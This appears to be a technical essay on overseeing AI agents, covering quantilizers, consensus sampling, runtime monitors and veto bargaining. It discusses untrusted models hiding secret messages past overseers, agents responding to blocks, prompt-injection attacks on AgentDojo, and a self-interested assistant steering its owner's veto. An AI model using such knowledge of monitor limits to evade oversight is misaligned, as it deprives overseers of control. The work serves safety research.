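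Hidden benefits are a problem because they can offset hidden costs in the average. Suppose each order in the top 1 percent has a hidden cost of 109 euros, and every other order has a hidden benefit of 1 euro. The average hidden cost is still 10 cents, but a 1% quantilizer incurs a hidden cost of 109 euros every time instead of at most 10.

Even when quantilizing is right, q has to suit the risk. Suppose the assistant's purchase plans save 10 euros on average, the savings are exponentially distributed, and the plans have an average hidden cost of 10 cents and no hidden benefits.

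| q | Average saving | Maximum average hidden cost | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | €10.00 | €0.10 | €9.90 |
| 10% | €33.03 | €1.00 | €32.03 |
| 1% | €56.05 | €10.00 | €46.05 |
| 0.1% | €79.08 | €100.00 | −€20.92 |

The saving grows with the logarithm of 1/q, but the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q, so beyond some point more selection makes the guarantee worse. The best q here is exactly 1%. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) also proposes setting the strength of selection by how much the system knows about the true goal, so that it optimises less in unfamiliar situations.

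Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated hopper was scored on leaning forward, although the goal was to stay up and travel far. A system trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers came closer to the real goal than the maximisers did in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation with the hopper but did somewhat worse than it in the other two games, including the only one where the guarantee applied. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

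These quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the highest-scoring games people had played, so they only approximated the top fraction. The pinball data contained 380 games, so a top tenth would be only 38. A veto-only overseer avoids this source of error because it draws from the base distribution itself. *Quantilization*, an overview page, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For language models, drawing and ranking drafts is now easy, but finding a base distribution one can trust is harder.

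### A forerunner in copyright protection

An overseer may have several models and believe that most of them are safe without knowing which. A way to use such models comes from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to prevent a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. They split the data in two and train one model on each half. If each work appears only once, one of the two models has never seen it and could reproduce it only by chance. They then give every text the smaller of its two probabilities and rescale:

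q(y) = min(p₁(y), p₂(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of these minimums over all texts, and it measures how much the two models overlap. No text becomes more than 1/Z times as likely as it is under either model, including the one that never saw the work. According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), this construction works with any training method.

Suppose that 50 percent of the time, each model outputs a poem found only in its own half of the data, and that otherwise both produce the same ordinary texts. Each poem has probability zero under the other model, so the combined system never outputs either poem. Z is 1/2, so the ordinary texts become twice as likely as they were under either model.

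The minimum rule is hard to compute for long texts and images, according to *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024). But an overseer can apply it with a randomised veto, drawing a text y from the first model and accepting it with probability min(1, p₂(y)/p₁(y)).

Vyas and colleagues also propose a simpler veto. The overseer draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is far more likely under that model than under one of the half-data models. They tested it on small images, with two images repeated until they made up about 2 percent of the training data. The overseer rejected 3.5 percent of drafts, and none of 2,000 released images copied either repeated image. The proven limit was much weaker and allowed a copy to be 2^501 times as likely as under a model trained without the image. They estimate that even this limit may be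 enough to prevent exact copies, since such a model would produce a given image exactly with a probability of only about 2^−7680. The estimate doesn't cover near copies.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend this approach to groups in which some models may be deliberately harmful. They are concerned with harms that inspection can't reveal, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking image. The overseer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which. It repeats the following steps up to R times:

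1. Pick a model at random and have it write a draft, y.
2. Get the probability of y under each of the k models.
3. Release y with probability (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the overseer rejects all R drafts, it abstains. With three models of which two are safe, a draft always passes if all three assign it the same probability. If one model assigns a draft a probability of 0.3 and the other two each assign it one in a million, the draft passes with a probability of about 0.000001/0.1, or once in 100,000 times.

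The chance of drawing y in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which is therefore the chance that the round releases y. Now take any set of harmful outputs. For each output in the set, the s smallest probabilities are on average no larger than those of the s safest models. So the chance that one round releases a harmful output is at most the average risk of those s models. Over R rounds, the union bound gives

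risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

The acceptance rate, Z, is the sum over all texts of the average of the s smallest probabilities. As with ordinary resampling,

P(abstention) = (1 − Z)^R

Suppose k = 3, s = 2, R = 10 and Z = 0.3, and each of the two safe models produces one harmful output in a million. The overseer abstains 2.8 percent of the time (0.7^10), and its risk of harm is at most one in 100,000, even if all of the third model's outputs are harmful. In that case, picking a model at random would carry a risk of about one in three.

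The actual risk is lower still. The overseer makes only 3.24 attempts on average, so by the version of the R-fold bound that uses this average, the risk is at most 3.24 in a million. Without a limit on attempts, the factor would still be only 1/Z, or 3.33. The limit is useful because the overseer usually doesn't know Z, which may be tiny. R limits the risk whatever Z is, and the overseer abstains more often when the models disagree.

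Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can abstain less often without a weaker guarantee against the worst case. They also show that the result is the same as if the safe models wrote R drafts and the untrusted models could only influence which draft, if any, to release. With R = 10 there are 11 choices (one of the ten drafts or none), so an untrusted model can pass on at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, of secret information per request.

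Consensus sampling was tested on 64-digit binary strings and on images. In the string test, one of three sources hid a secret message in its strings. Longer messages were less likely to come from the safe sources by chance, and consensus sampling suppressed them more strongly. In the image test, two sources were ordinary runs of an image model and the third hid a 20-digit number in its images. Over 30 requests, the overseer never released an image with a hidden number, and the abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one attempt to zero with four.

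Kalai and colleagues call the image test a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, which gives a Z of about 1/2. With only 30 requests, the true rate of harmful releases could be as high as 12 percent.

### When safe models don't overlap

Two safe models may both write good notes but word them differently. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Z could be as low as 0.1, and ten attempts would then end in abstention 35 percent of the time. Guaranteeing a Z of 0.3 would require an overlap of 0.6.

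For long texts the overlap can be far smaller. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models with 350 million parameters each on separate parts of the same dataset. When they applied the minimum rule to each token, the limit on the increase in a token's probability averaged 0.23 bits. Over 100 tokens this adds up to about 23 bits, or a factor of 7 million. This may be acceptable for copyright, because the chance of reproducing a given 100-token passage by accident is far smaller, at very roughly 2^−320. But if the safe models do harm once in a million outputs, multiplying that rate by 7 million gives a limit above 100%, so there is no guarantee.

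Kalai and colleagues regard small overlap as a central limitation. They expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. They also suggest giving the models a common target. For example, a small trusted model could write the final output, while larger models supply hints or check the result.

Even with better overlap, the guarantee is no better than the models if they all share a flaw, and nobody may be able to verify that s of them are safe. The risk also adds up over repeated use, so a limit of one in 100,000 per request becomes 10 percent over 10,000 requests. Like a quantilizer's guarantee, this one doesn't cover harm that arises only from several outputs together.

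### Giving up abstention

In December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposed *reliable consensus sampling*, which always gives an answer. If all R drafts fail, the overseer goes back to them and shortlists up to s drafts with the highest acceptance ratios. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, and releases the draft with the largest total. The limit on risk then becomes

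risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that this last step releases something harmful. In the example with ten attempts, the first term is still one in 100,000. But if ρ is 10 percent, the second term is 0.28 percent, which is about 280 times as large. The proof gives no limit on ρ below 1.

The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is above zero. But R must be much larger than 1/Z. If Z is one in a million and R is 1,000, then 99.9 percent of requests still reach the last step.

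In the paper's simulations, the "safe rate" was the share of requests that ended with a response from a safe model, so abstentions lowered the original method's safe rate. The table separates abstentions from responses by unsafe models.

| Method and setting | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsafe minority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Reliable, unsafe minority | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
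| Original, unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Reliable, unsafe models collude | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version gives far more answers, and a larger share of them come from safe models. But in both settings it releases a response from an unsafe model about twice as often per request. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than no answer. The table can't show how many answers were harmful, because an unsafe model can write the same harmless draft that the safe models would have written.

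### Why these bounds don't cover rewriting

All these guarantees limit how much more likely an output can become than it is under some trusted distribution. If an overseer writes the output itself, there may be no such limit. In Carey's account of Taylor's optimality theorem, if a strategy ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, the strategy's hidden cost can be arbitrarily large, however safe the base distribution is.

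Suppose the assistant would type 4,800 euros instead of 480 once in a billion payments. An overseer that can only choose among ten payments the assistant proposes will release this error at most once in 100 million requests. An overseer that types the amount itself might make the error once in 1,000 payments, and that rate can't be estimated from the assistant's record. The same is true when consensus sampling abstains on a note and the owner writes it instead. The owner may well be more reliable than the models, but the evidence for that has to come from the owner's record.

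## Which rules a blocking monitor can enforce

Quantilizers and consensus sampling don't limit harm that arises only from several actions together, such as the ten orders on credit that bankrupt the shop. A monitor that remembers earlier actions can limit such harm, for example by blocking any order on credit that would raise the shop's debt above 5,000 euros. But there are rules about sequences that no monitor that can only block can enforce, even if its judge never makes a mistake. We assume such a judge for now, to separate this limit from the effects of errors.

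### Soundness and transparency

Most of the theory comes from computer security, where monitors watch programs that nobody fully trusts. An *execution* is the sequence of actions a program takes. It may be infinite, because a server or an assistant can keep running indefinitely. The monitor receives the sequence the program proposes and determines the sequence that takes effect.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require a monitor that enforces a rule to be *sound* and *transparent*. A monitor is sound if the sequence of actions that takes effect obeys the rule, whatever the program proposes. It is transparent if it leaves alone any proposed sequence that already obeys the rule. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A monitor that blocks everything is sound for any rule that permits doing nothing, and one that allows everything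 is transparent.

Results about what monitors can enforce therefore depend on how strictly one defines transparency. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, consider a loose definition that lets a monitor drop any action, even a permitted one. Under this definition, a monitor that blocks everything "enforces" every rule that an empty sequence obeys. Under the strict definition, a monitor must leave compliant sequences unchanged. Below, transparency has the strict meaning unless stated otherwise.

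Some requirements can only be checked by comparing several possible executions. Suppose the assistant negotiates with a supplier, and its offers must not depend on the highest price the owner would secretly accept. Checking this requires comparing its offers with those it would have made if the secret price had been different, but a monitor sees only the execution that happens. It can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, for example by blocking all messages to the supplier once the assistant has opened the file with the secret price. But this also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

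### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors whose only response to an imminent violation is to halt the program. He showed in 2000 that they can enforce only safety properties. Formally, a rule P is a safety property if every execution σ that violates it has a finite beginning σ′ that no continuation can repair:

σ violates P ⇒ there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that every sequence starting with σ′ violates P

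For the rule "never pay the same invoice twice", σ′ ends with the second payment, because nothing the assistant does afterwards can make the sequence compliant.

Schneider argues that a monitor that works by halting a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions. First, whether an execution breaks the rule must depend on that execution alone, because the monitor observes only one. Second, if a finite sequence of actions breaks the rule, every continuation of it must too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation on the chance that later actions will repair it. Third, every violation must be recognisable after a finite number of steps, because the monitor must act by then.

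A monitor needs only two states to enforce the ban on sending messages after reading a file. In the state "file not read", it allows every action. Reading the file moves it to the state "file read", where it allows everything except sending. Other rules need more states, but the state always records the past events that affect what the monitor allows. An owner can enforce several rules at once by running their monitors side by side.

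Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce any safety property by halting alone, provided a computer can check the property and the empty sequence satisfies it. If doing nothing violated the property, the monitor would have nothing compliant to let through. The researchers call these monitors *truncation automata* because they can only cut an execution short.

This result assumes that the monitor can stop every action. Schneider gives an example where it can't, a rule that forbids making any user wait more than 60 seconds for a printer. The rule is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but no monitor can enforce it, because no monitor can stop time from passing. If the limit were 60 steps of the program instead, the monitor could enforce the rule by halting the program before the 61st step, although the user would then never get the printer.

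Rules that require something to happen eventually are usually *liveness properties*, meaning that any finite sequence of actions can still satisfy them if the right actions follow. "The assistant eventually sends the annual accounts" is an example. If the assistant never sends them, it breaks the rule, but a monitor can never be sure that it has. Schneider describes a related problem in online trade. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery because the seller can still do nothing.

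### Dropping, adding and holding back actions

A monitor for an AI agent usually blocks the offending action and lets the agent continue. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) calls a monitor that can only drop actions in this way a *suppression automaton*. An *insertion automaton* can only add actions of its own, and an *edit automaton* can do both.

In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) describe a server that should answer each request before it accepts another, but sometimes ignores a request. After the first request, their monitor drops every further request until the server answers. Here too, the monitor prevents a second unanswered request but doesn't make the server answer the first. They prove that suppression can enforce every rule in the safety part of a very expressive logic, and they give a procedure for turning such a rule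 into a monitor.

Khoury and Hallé describe monitors that can insert actions but can't block them. Such a monitor can close a file the program has left open, or open one just before the program writes to it. It can even enforce a ban on performing the same action twice in a row, by always inserting a different action in between. This requires a looser definition of transparency that permits additions, because the monitor also adds actions to sequences that already obey the rule.

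An edit automaton can hold actions back by combining suppression and insertion. It suppresses an action, lets the program continue as if the action had taken effect, and inserts the held actions once the whole sequence complies with the rule. Similarly, a database makes the changes in a transaction visible only when the transaction is complete.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method enforces every *infinite renewal property* that a computer can check and that the empty sequence obeys. A rule is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite execution σ,

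σ obeys P ⇔ infinitely many finite beginnings of σ obey P

The monitor releases all the actions it has held whenever the sequence so far complies with the rule. If an infinite execution complies, this keeps happening, so every action eventually takes effect. If the execution violates the rule, the releases eventually stop, and the monitor blocks every action proposed after the last one.

All safety properties are renewal properties, so an edit automaton can enforce everything a truncation automaton can. It can also enforce some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually record an audit". Other renewal properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is the rule that a graphics program must finish configuring each window and display it before configuring another, and must do nothing else.

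Edit automata can enforce slightly more than renewal properties. If the actions so far leave only one compliant continuation, the monitor can disregard the program's further actions and carry out that continuation itself. Ligatti and colleagues think this adds little in practice.

### Every payment needs a confirmation

Suppose the shop's rule is that the assistant must eventually send the supplier a confirmation after every payment, and that one confirmation can cover several earlier payments. This rule isn't a safety property, because an assistant that has paid but not yet confirmed can still confirm later, however long the owner has waited.

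An edit automaton can enforce the rule. When the assistant orders a payment, the monitor holds it back but reports that it has gone through. When the assistant writes the confirmation, the monitor releases both in their original order. If the assistant never writes the confirmation, no money leaves the account.

Now suppose that payments are irreversible and that the monitor must allow or block each one as soon as the assistant proposes it. If the monitor blocks the payment, it isn't transparent, because the assistant might have been about to confirm. If it allows the payment, it isn't sound, because the assistant might never confirm. Ray uses this case to show that such a monitor is strictly weaker than an edit automaton.

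The edit automaton succeeds only if it can also hold back everything the assistant does between the payment and the confirmation, so that the actions stay in order. Khoury and Hallé make this point about a similar rule, that a program must release any resource it has acquired. A monitor can enforce that rule only if it can both block and insert every action between the acquisition and the release.

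The assistant may also need the real result of an action. If the confirmation has to quote a transaction number from the bank, the assistant can't write it until the payment has gone through, but the monitor won't release the payment until it has the confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues point out the same problem with email, since a monitor can't pretend to have sent a message and then wait for the reply.

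If each payment needs its own confirmation, holding back can fail even without these obstacles. Consider this sequence:

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

The assistant confirms every payment, so the infinite sequence complies. But after the first payment, there is always at least one it has yet to confirm, so no beginning of the sequence that includes a payment complies, and the monitor would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues use a sequence of this form, with programs that open and close resources, to show that such rules aren't renewal properties. A monitor that could change the order could release each payment together with its confirmation. The shop would probably accept this, but the monitor would no longer be strictly transparent.

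If a monitor can only block, its owner can enforce a safety property instead. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but blocks some executions that the weaker rule permits. If the bank offers a type of payment that automatically sends a confirmation, the monitor could block all other types. Otherwise, it could block any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This wouldn't guarantee that every payment is confirmed, but there could never be more than one unconfirmed payment at a time. It would also prevent the assistant from paying ten invoices at once, even when doing so would be harmless.

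### The 2026 theory for agents with tools

In July 2026 Ray adapted this theory to AI agents that send emails, transfer money and use other tools. The monitor, called a *gate*, decides whether to allow each action before it takes effect, based on the proposed action and those that have already taken effect. Actions can carry any data, such as amounts and addresses, so infinitely many actions are possible.

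Ray's running example is an assistant with three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list, transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user has revoked its access. To enforce the transfer rule, the gate keeps a daily total for each recipient. If the limit is 1,000 euros and the assistant has already sent a supplier 700 euros today, the gate blocks a transfer of 480 euros but allows one of 300. The gate needs a judge to recognise personal data, and the theorem assumes the judge makes no mistakes.

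Suppose that at least one infinite sequence of actions obeys the rule. The characterisation theorem then states that

a gate can enforce a rule ⇔ the rule is a safety property, and a program can decide whether any given finite sequence already violates it

If the rule meets both conditions, the gate adds each proposed action to the history, runs the program on the result, and blocks the action if it would complete a violation. The gate is sound because it lets no violation be completed, and it is transparent because no compliant sequence starts with a violating one.

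For the converse, suppose the rule isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which every finite beginning can be extended to a compliant sequence. When the agent proposes x₁, it may be starting a compliant sequence, so a transparent gate has to allow it. The same is true of x₂ and every later action. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden sequence and so isn't sound. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a transparent gate has to allow each of these actions with probability 1.

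A gate that enforces a rule also provides the program the theorem requires. To check whether a sequence violates the rule, one can feed it to the gate and see whether the gate blocks anything.

The theorem needs a small correction because Ray's formal definition of soundness counts only violations that are certain after a finite number of actions. The payment rule has no such violations, so a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it, which contradicts the theorem. The proof works if soundness requires the entire sequence of actions that takes effect to obey the rule, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues.

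An owner may also want to check a set of rules before using it, for example to make sure a typo hasn't left the rules unable to block anything. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether rules can ever block something if they may use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. Such rules can simulate any computer program, and the question then amounts to whether that program halts. The question becomes decidable if the counters only rise and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Spending limits, quotas and bans on sending after a user revokes access can all be written this way.

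### Substituting an action instead of blocking it

Ray also considers gates that can replace a proposed action with another. These gates can't enforce any more rules than gates that only block. The forbidden sequence in the proof looks compliant at every step, and a transparent gate must not block or replace any action in a compliant sequence. In the payment example, replacing the payment with something else breaks transparency, and replacing it with an equivalent payment doesn't solve the original problem.

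Substitution can still save useful work when the judge wrongly rejects an action. Let f be the false-block rate, and let c be the cost of a substitute on a scale where a block costs 1 and the original action costs 0. Then

expected cost per good action ≤ c × f

compared with f if the gate simply blocks. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 2 percent of good payments. Instead of blocking them, it could save each one as a draft for the owner to approve, which loses perhaps a fifth as much value. The average loss then falls from 2 to 0.4 percent of what it would cost to block every good payment.

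This assumes that a suitable substitute always exists and can't itself complete a violation. Saving a draft meets the condition for rules about money, because saving a draft moves no money. Passing the decision to a person meets it only if the person never chooses a forbidden action. Ray makes no claim about people who sometimes do.

### Events that the monitor can't block

In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham developed *supervisory control theory* for factories, traffic systems and other machinery that moves from one event to the next. A supervisor watches the machinery, called the *plant*, and can disable some events. The plant then does any one of the things that remain possible. This resembles a token veto, but some events in a plant are *uncontrollable*, meaning the supervisor can't disable them.

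Let L be the set of all sequences the plant can produce, K the set of sequences the owner wants to permit, including all their beginnings, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. In the notation of Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, slightly simplified, K is *controllable* if

for every s in K and every u in Σᵤ: if su is in L, then su is in K

Here su is the sequence s followed by the event u. This condition means that no uncontrollable event can take the plant from a permitted sequence to a forbidden one. If the supervisor can see every event, it can permit exactly the sequences in K if and only if K is controllable.

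One of Reniers and Cai's examples is a small production line. Machine 1 makes parts and puts them in a buffer with room for one part, and machine 2 takes them out. The supervisor can prevent either machine from starting a job, but not from finishing one. Machine 1 must never finish a part while the buffer is full.

Suppose machine 1 has filled the buffer and then started another part while machine 2 is idle. The buffer hasn't overflowed yet, but machine 1 may finish at any time and overflow it, and the supervisor can't stop machine 1 from finishing. The set of all sequences without an overflow is therefore not controllable. To prevent an overflow, the supervisor has to keep machine 1 from starting while the buffer is full.

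This makes the supervisor stricter than the rule itself, since machine 1 might have finished only after machine 2 had emptied the buffer. If two sets of sequences are controllable, so is their union. The rule therefore always contains a single largest controllable set, so a designer never has to choose between equally good ways of being strict.

A shop can face the same problem. Suppose the assistant must never let more than 500 euros leave the account in a day, and it proposes to authorise a supplier to collect payments by direct debit. The authorisation moves no money, but it lets the supplier collect any amount later, and the monitor can't block the collection. If the bank doesn't offer a limit on direct debits, the monitor has to block the authorisation.

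Khoury and Hallé combine this idea with edit automata by sorting actions into four categories, according to whether the monitor can block them and whether it can perform them. The table applies these categories to the shop.

| | Monitor can block it | Monitor can't block it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor can perform it** | Saving a file | Waiting before the next step |
| **Monitor can't perform it** | A payment that needs a password the monitor doesn't have | A supplier's email arriving |

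In Schneider's model, the monitor can block any action but can't perform any itself. In Ligatti and colleagues' model, it can block or perform any action. Khoury and Hallé prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can neither block nor perform any action can enforce only the rule that permits everything.

### What forcing an event adds

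Reniers and Cai let the supervisor *force* certain events, meaning it can make one of them happen before anything else does. Suppose the supervisor in the production line can force machine 2 to start. It can then let machine 1 start while the buffer is full, provided machine 2 is idle, because it can force machine 2 to take the part out of the buffer before machine 1 finishes.

If machine 2 is busy, the supervisor still has to prevent machine 1 from starting, unless it can also force machine 2 to finish its job. In another example, where the machines can break down, the supervisor can create room by forcing a repair of machine 2. A supervisor that can force such actions can therefore permit behaviour that it would otherwise have to forbid, because it can avert the danger later.

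The condition for a supervisor to exist becomes weaker. After every sequence s in K, at least one of the following must now be true:

- every uncontrollable event that can follow s leads to another sequence in K
- some forcible event f leads to a sequence sf in K, and K permits no events after s except forcible ones

The second condition excludes other events because forcing one event prevents all the others from happening at that moment. Reniers and Cai prove that a single largest set of sequences that a supervisor can permit still exists. Forcing does not make the worst-case time to compute this set grow faster with the size of the plant.

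A supervisor can force only events that the plant can produce at that moment, and the forced event has to happen before any other event. If machine 1 could finish before machine 2 responded to the command, forcing would not prevent an overflow. The power to force an event is also separate from the power to block it. For example, an air traffic controller may be able to make a plane land within 15 minutes but can't keep it in the air forever.

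### Forcing with incomplete information

Forcing an action is harder when the monitor can't see everything. Suppose the monitor can make payments itself and a shop has an invoice due today. The owner may already have paid it in cash, which the monitor can't see. The monitor has to make the same decision whether or not the owner has paid, so it risks either paying twice or leaving the invoice to be paid late.

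In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (July 2026), Tong and Cai study supervisors that can force events but not disable them. They show that a problem can arise even when the forced event is harmless in every case. Their example is abstract, but we can picture it as a boiler in one of three conditions that look the same to the supervisor.

| Actual condition | What can happen next |
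|---|---|
| A | An alarm or a status report |
| B | An alarm or overheating |
| C | An alarm or a normal shutdown |

Only overheating is forbidden, and the supervisor can force an alarm or a status report, but it can't prevent overheating without also preventing something harmless. If it forces an alarm, the boiler can't overheat, but the boiler also never sends a status report in condition A. If it requires either an alarm or a status report, both remain possible in A, but the boiler can never shut down normally in C. If it forces nothing, or only a status report, the boiler may overheat in B.

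Tong and Cai call the condition for avoiding such conflicts *forcing consistency*. For each observation, a single set of events to force must work after every sequence that fits the observation. If any events in the set are possible after a given sequence, the rule must permit all and only the events in the set that are possible. If none are possible, the rule must permit every possible event.

A supervisor can permit exactly the desired sequences if and only if this condition holds. But two sets of sequences can each satisfy the condition while their union does not, so there is generally no single least restrictive supervisor. The designer then has to decide which harmless behaviour to give up.

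### When the agent does nothing

An AI monitor that can only block is in the same position as the classical supervisor. It can keep the assistant from paying twice, exceeding a limit or writing to the wrong person, as long as it can stop every action that would lead to a violation. But it can't make the assistant pay an invoice, warn a customer or cancel a mistaken order.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that an unlimited token veto can dictate any text in the support, because a language model must produce some next token as long as the software keeps running it, whereas an agent doesn't have to act. If the monitor blocks everything except the payment due today, the agent may make the payment, or it may keep proposing other actions until the deadline has passed.

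If doing nothing is dangerous, the monitor needs some power to act. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, design monitors for the small computers that run pumps and valves in industrial plants. Malicious software on such a controller could cause damage by withholding a command as well as by sending a wrong one. The monitor, a kind of edit automaton, suppresses incorrect commands and sends its own when the controller fails to send correct ones. It runs on separate hardware without internet access. Lanotte and colleagues tested it against five kinds of malicious software in a simulated water treatment system.

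Their monitor can do this because a formal specification determines which commands are correct in each working cycle. No such specification exists for most of an assistant's work, such as replying to an angry customer. But the owner could let the monitor take a few fixed actions, such as sending an alert if the assistant hasn't paid an invoice the day before it's due. That alert would be the monitor's own output, so the monitor would no longer be a veto-only overseer.

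## How proposers respond to being vetoed

An overseer that vetoes a draft email can hide the veto by discarding the draft and sending the original request again. Each new draft then follows the base distribution, so the formulas for resampling hold. An agent, however, usually notices a veto. If a monitor blocks a payment, the agent sees that the money hasn't moved and takes this into account when choosing its next action. It may correct the payment, propose it again, try something else or give up.

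How the proposer responds to a veto can change how much harm gets through. In the earlier example, 10 percent of proposals were bad and the judge missed 5 percent of those, so 0.6 percent of released outputs were bad. If half of the proposals that follow a veto are bad, perhaps because the agent is struggling with a task it can't do properly, that share rises to 1.0 percent.

### Why unmonitored behaviour isn't enough

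In July 2026, alongside the theorem on which rules a gate can enforce, Ray proved that records of unmonitored behaviour can't determine how well a monitor will work, even when combined with the judge's scores for fixed examples. The proof compares two assistants that each take two actions. Each assistant's first action is bad, say, 10 percent of the time, and the judge gives every action the same score. If the monitor allows the first action, both assistants take a good action next. If the monitor blocks it, assistant A still takes a good action next, but assistant B's next action is bad half the time.

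To prevent all bad actions, the monitor must block the first action of either assistant. It can then allow A's second action, so it blocks an average of 0.9 good actions with A. With B it must block the second action too, and the average is 1.4. The two assistants behave identically without a monitor, so the owner can't tell from records of their unmonitored behavior which one they have.

If the monitor does know how the agent responds, it can take this into account. Let b be the probability that the proposed action is bad, λ the weight the owner puts on harm, and w the cost of blocking a good action. Let Γ be the amount by which expected future costs are higher after a block than after permission. Ray shows that the monitor should block if

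λb − w(1 − b) ≥ Γ

With λ = 10, w = 1 and b = 30 percent, the left side is 2.3, so blocking is right unless the agent's reaction adds more than 2.3 to future costs. Keeping a record of earlier blocks also helps. Ray calculated the lowest cost of keeping the risk of harm at 5 percent in a two-step model in which the agent may retry. The cost was 0.55 for a monitor that used the full history, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one that used the same threshold at both steps.

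Ray also ran a real agent on AgentDojo, where an attacker has planted instructions in some of the material the agent reads. Each condition had 949 runs.

| | Actions blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient monitor | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict monitor | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

In a separate test, Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without each monitor. The strict monitor clearly reduced successful attacks, with 34 succeeding only without it and 5 only with it. The lenient monitor's improvement could be due to chance, since 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it.

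Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only in the monitored run as proof that the monitors changed what the agent did next, because merely removing actions from a fixed sequence could not make a failed attack succeed. Some of these cases may be chance, since an agent can act differently in two runs of the same task. Comparing two unmonitored runs would show how many.

### A proposer with its own aims

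A proposer that wants something different from its overseer may also take the veto into account when choosing what to propose. Political scientists have studied this situation because many parliaments, boards and voters can only accept or reject what someone else puts to them. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses school boards and other bodies that propose a budget to voters. If the voters reject the budget, spending reverts to a level already set by law.

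The same model fits a shop whose assistant comes from an advertising company. The shop now spends nothing on advertisements, the owner would like to spend €100 a month, and the assistant aims for €300. Suppose the owner dislikes overspending by any given amount as much as underspending by that amount.

The owner would reject 3 because it is further from 1 than 0 is. The assistant therefore offers 2, the highest amount the owner considers no worse than 0. Romer and Rosenthal assume that people accept when they are indifferent, but the assistant could make sure of acceptance by offering slightly less than 2. The veto keeps spending below 3 but leaves the owner no better off than with no advertising. An owner who could amend the proposal would change the 2 to a 1.

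This result assumes that the assistant knows the owner's ideal, that it makes a single offer, and that refusing the offer leaves the owner with something bad.

### A better fallback

The assistant's power comes from the fallback, which is what happens if the owner refuses. If the owner's ideal is 1 and the fallback s is below 1, the assistant offers 2 − s or 3, whichever is lower.

| Spending if the owner refuses | Spending that results | Distance from the owner's ideal |
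|---|---|---|
| €0 | €200 | €100 |
| €50 | €150 | €50 |
| €100 | €100 | €0 |
| €150 | €150 | €50 |

The owner can therefore gain by letting the assistant spend €50 a month without permission, because refusing a proposal then does the owner less harm. Romer and Rosenthal found the same apparent paradox in public budgets, where most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them. In Oregon, for example, a school board needed voters' approval only for budgets above a legal limit based on the district's spending in 1916. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with lower limits will have budgets at least as high as those of districts with higher limits.

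The last row shows a different weakness. If spending is already €150, the owner would gladly approve a cut to €100, but the assistant never proposes one.

### Unknown preferences and repeated offers

If the assistant doesn't know the owner's ideal, the owner may veto an offer of €200. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that the proposer may then do best by offering a menu. Under some conditions, the best menu contains every amount between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal, so an owner whose ideal lies in that range picks it. This holds, for example, when higher ideals in that range are less likely than lower ones. If higher ideals are instead more likely, and the proposer's loss grows in proportion to the distance from its ideal, the proposer offers only that ideal. An owner who probably shares the proposer's aims gets less choice, because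 the proposer has less reason to fear a veto.

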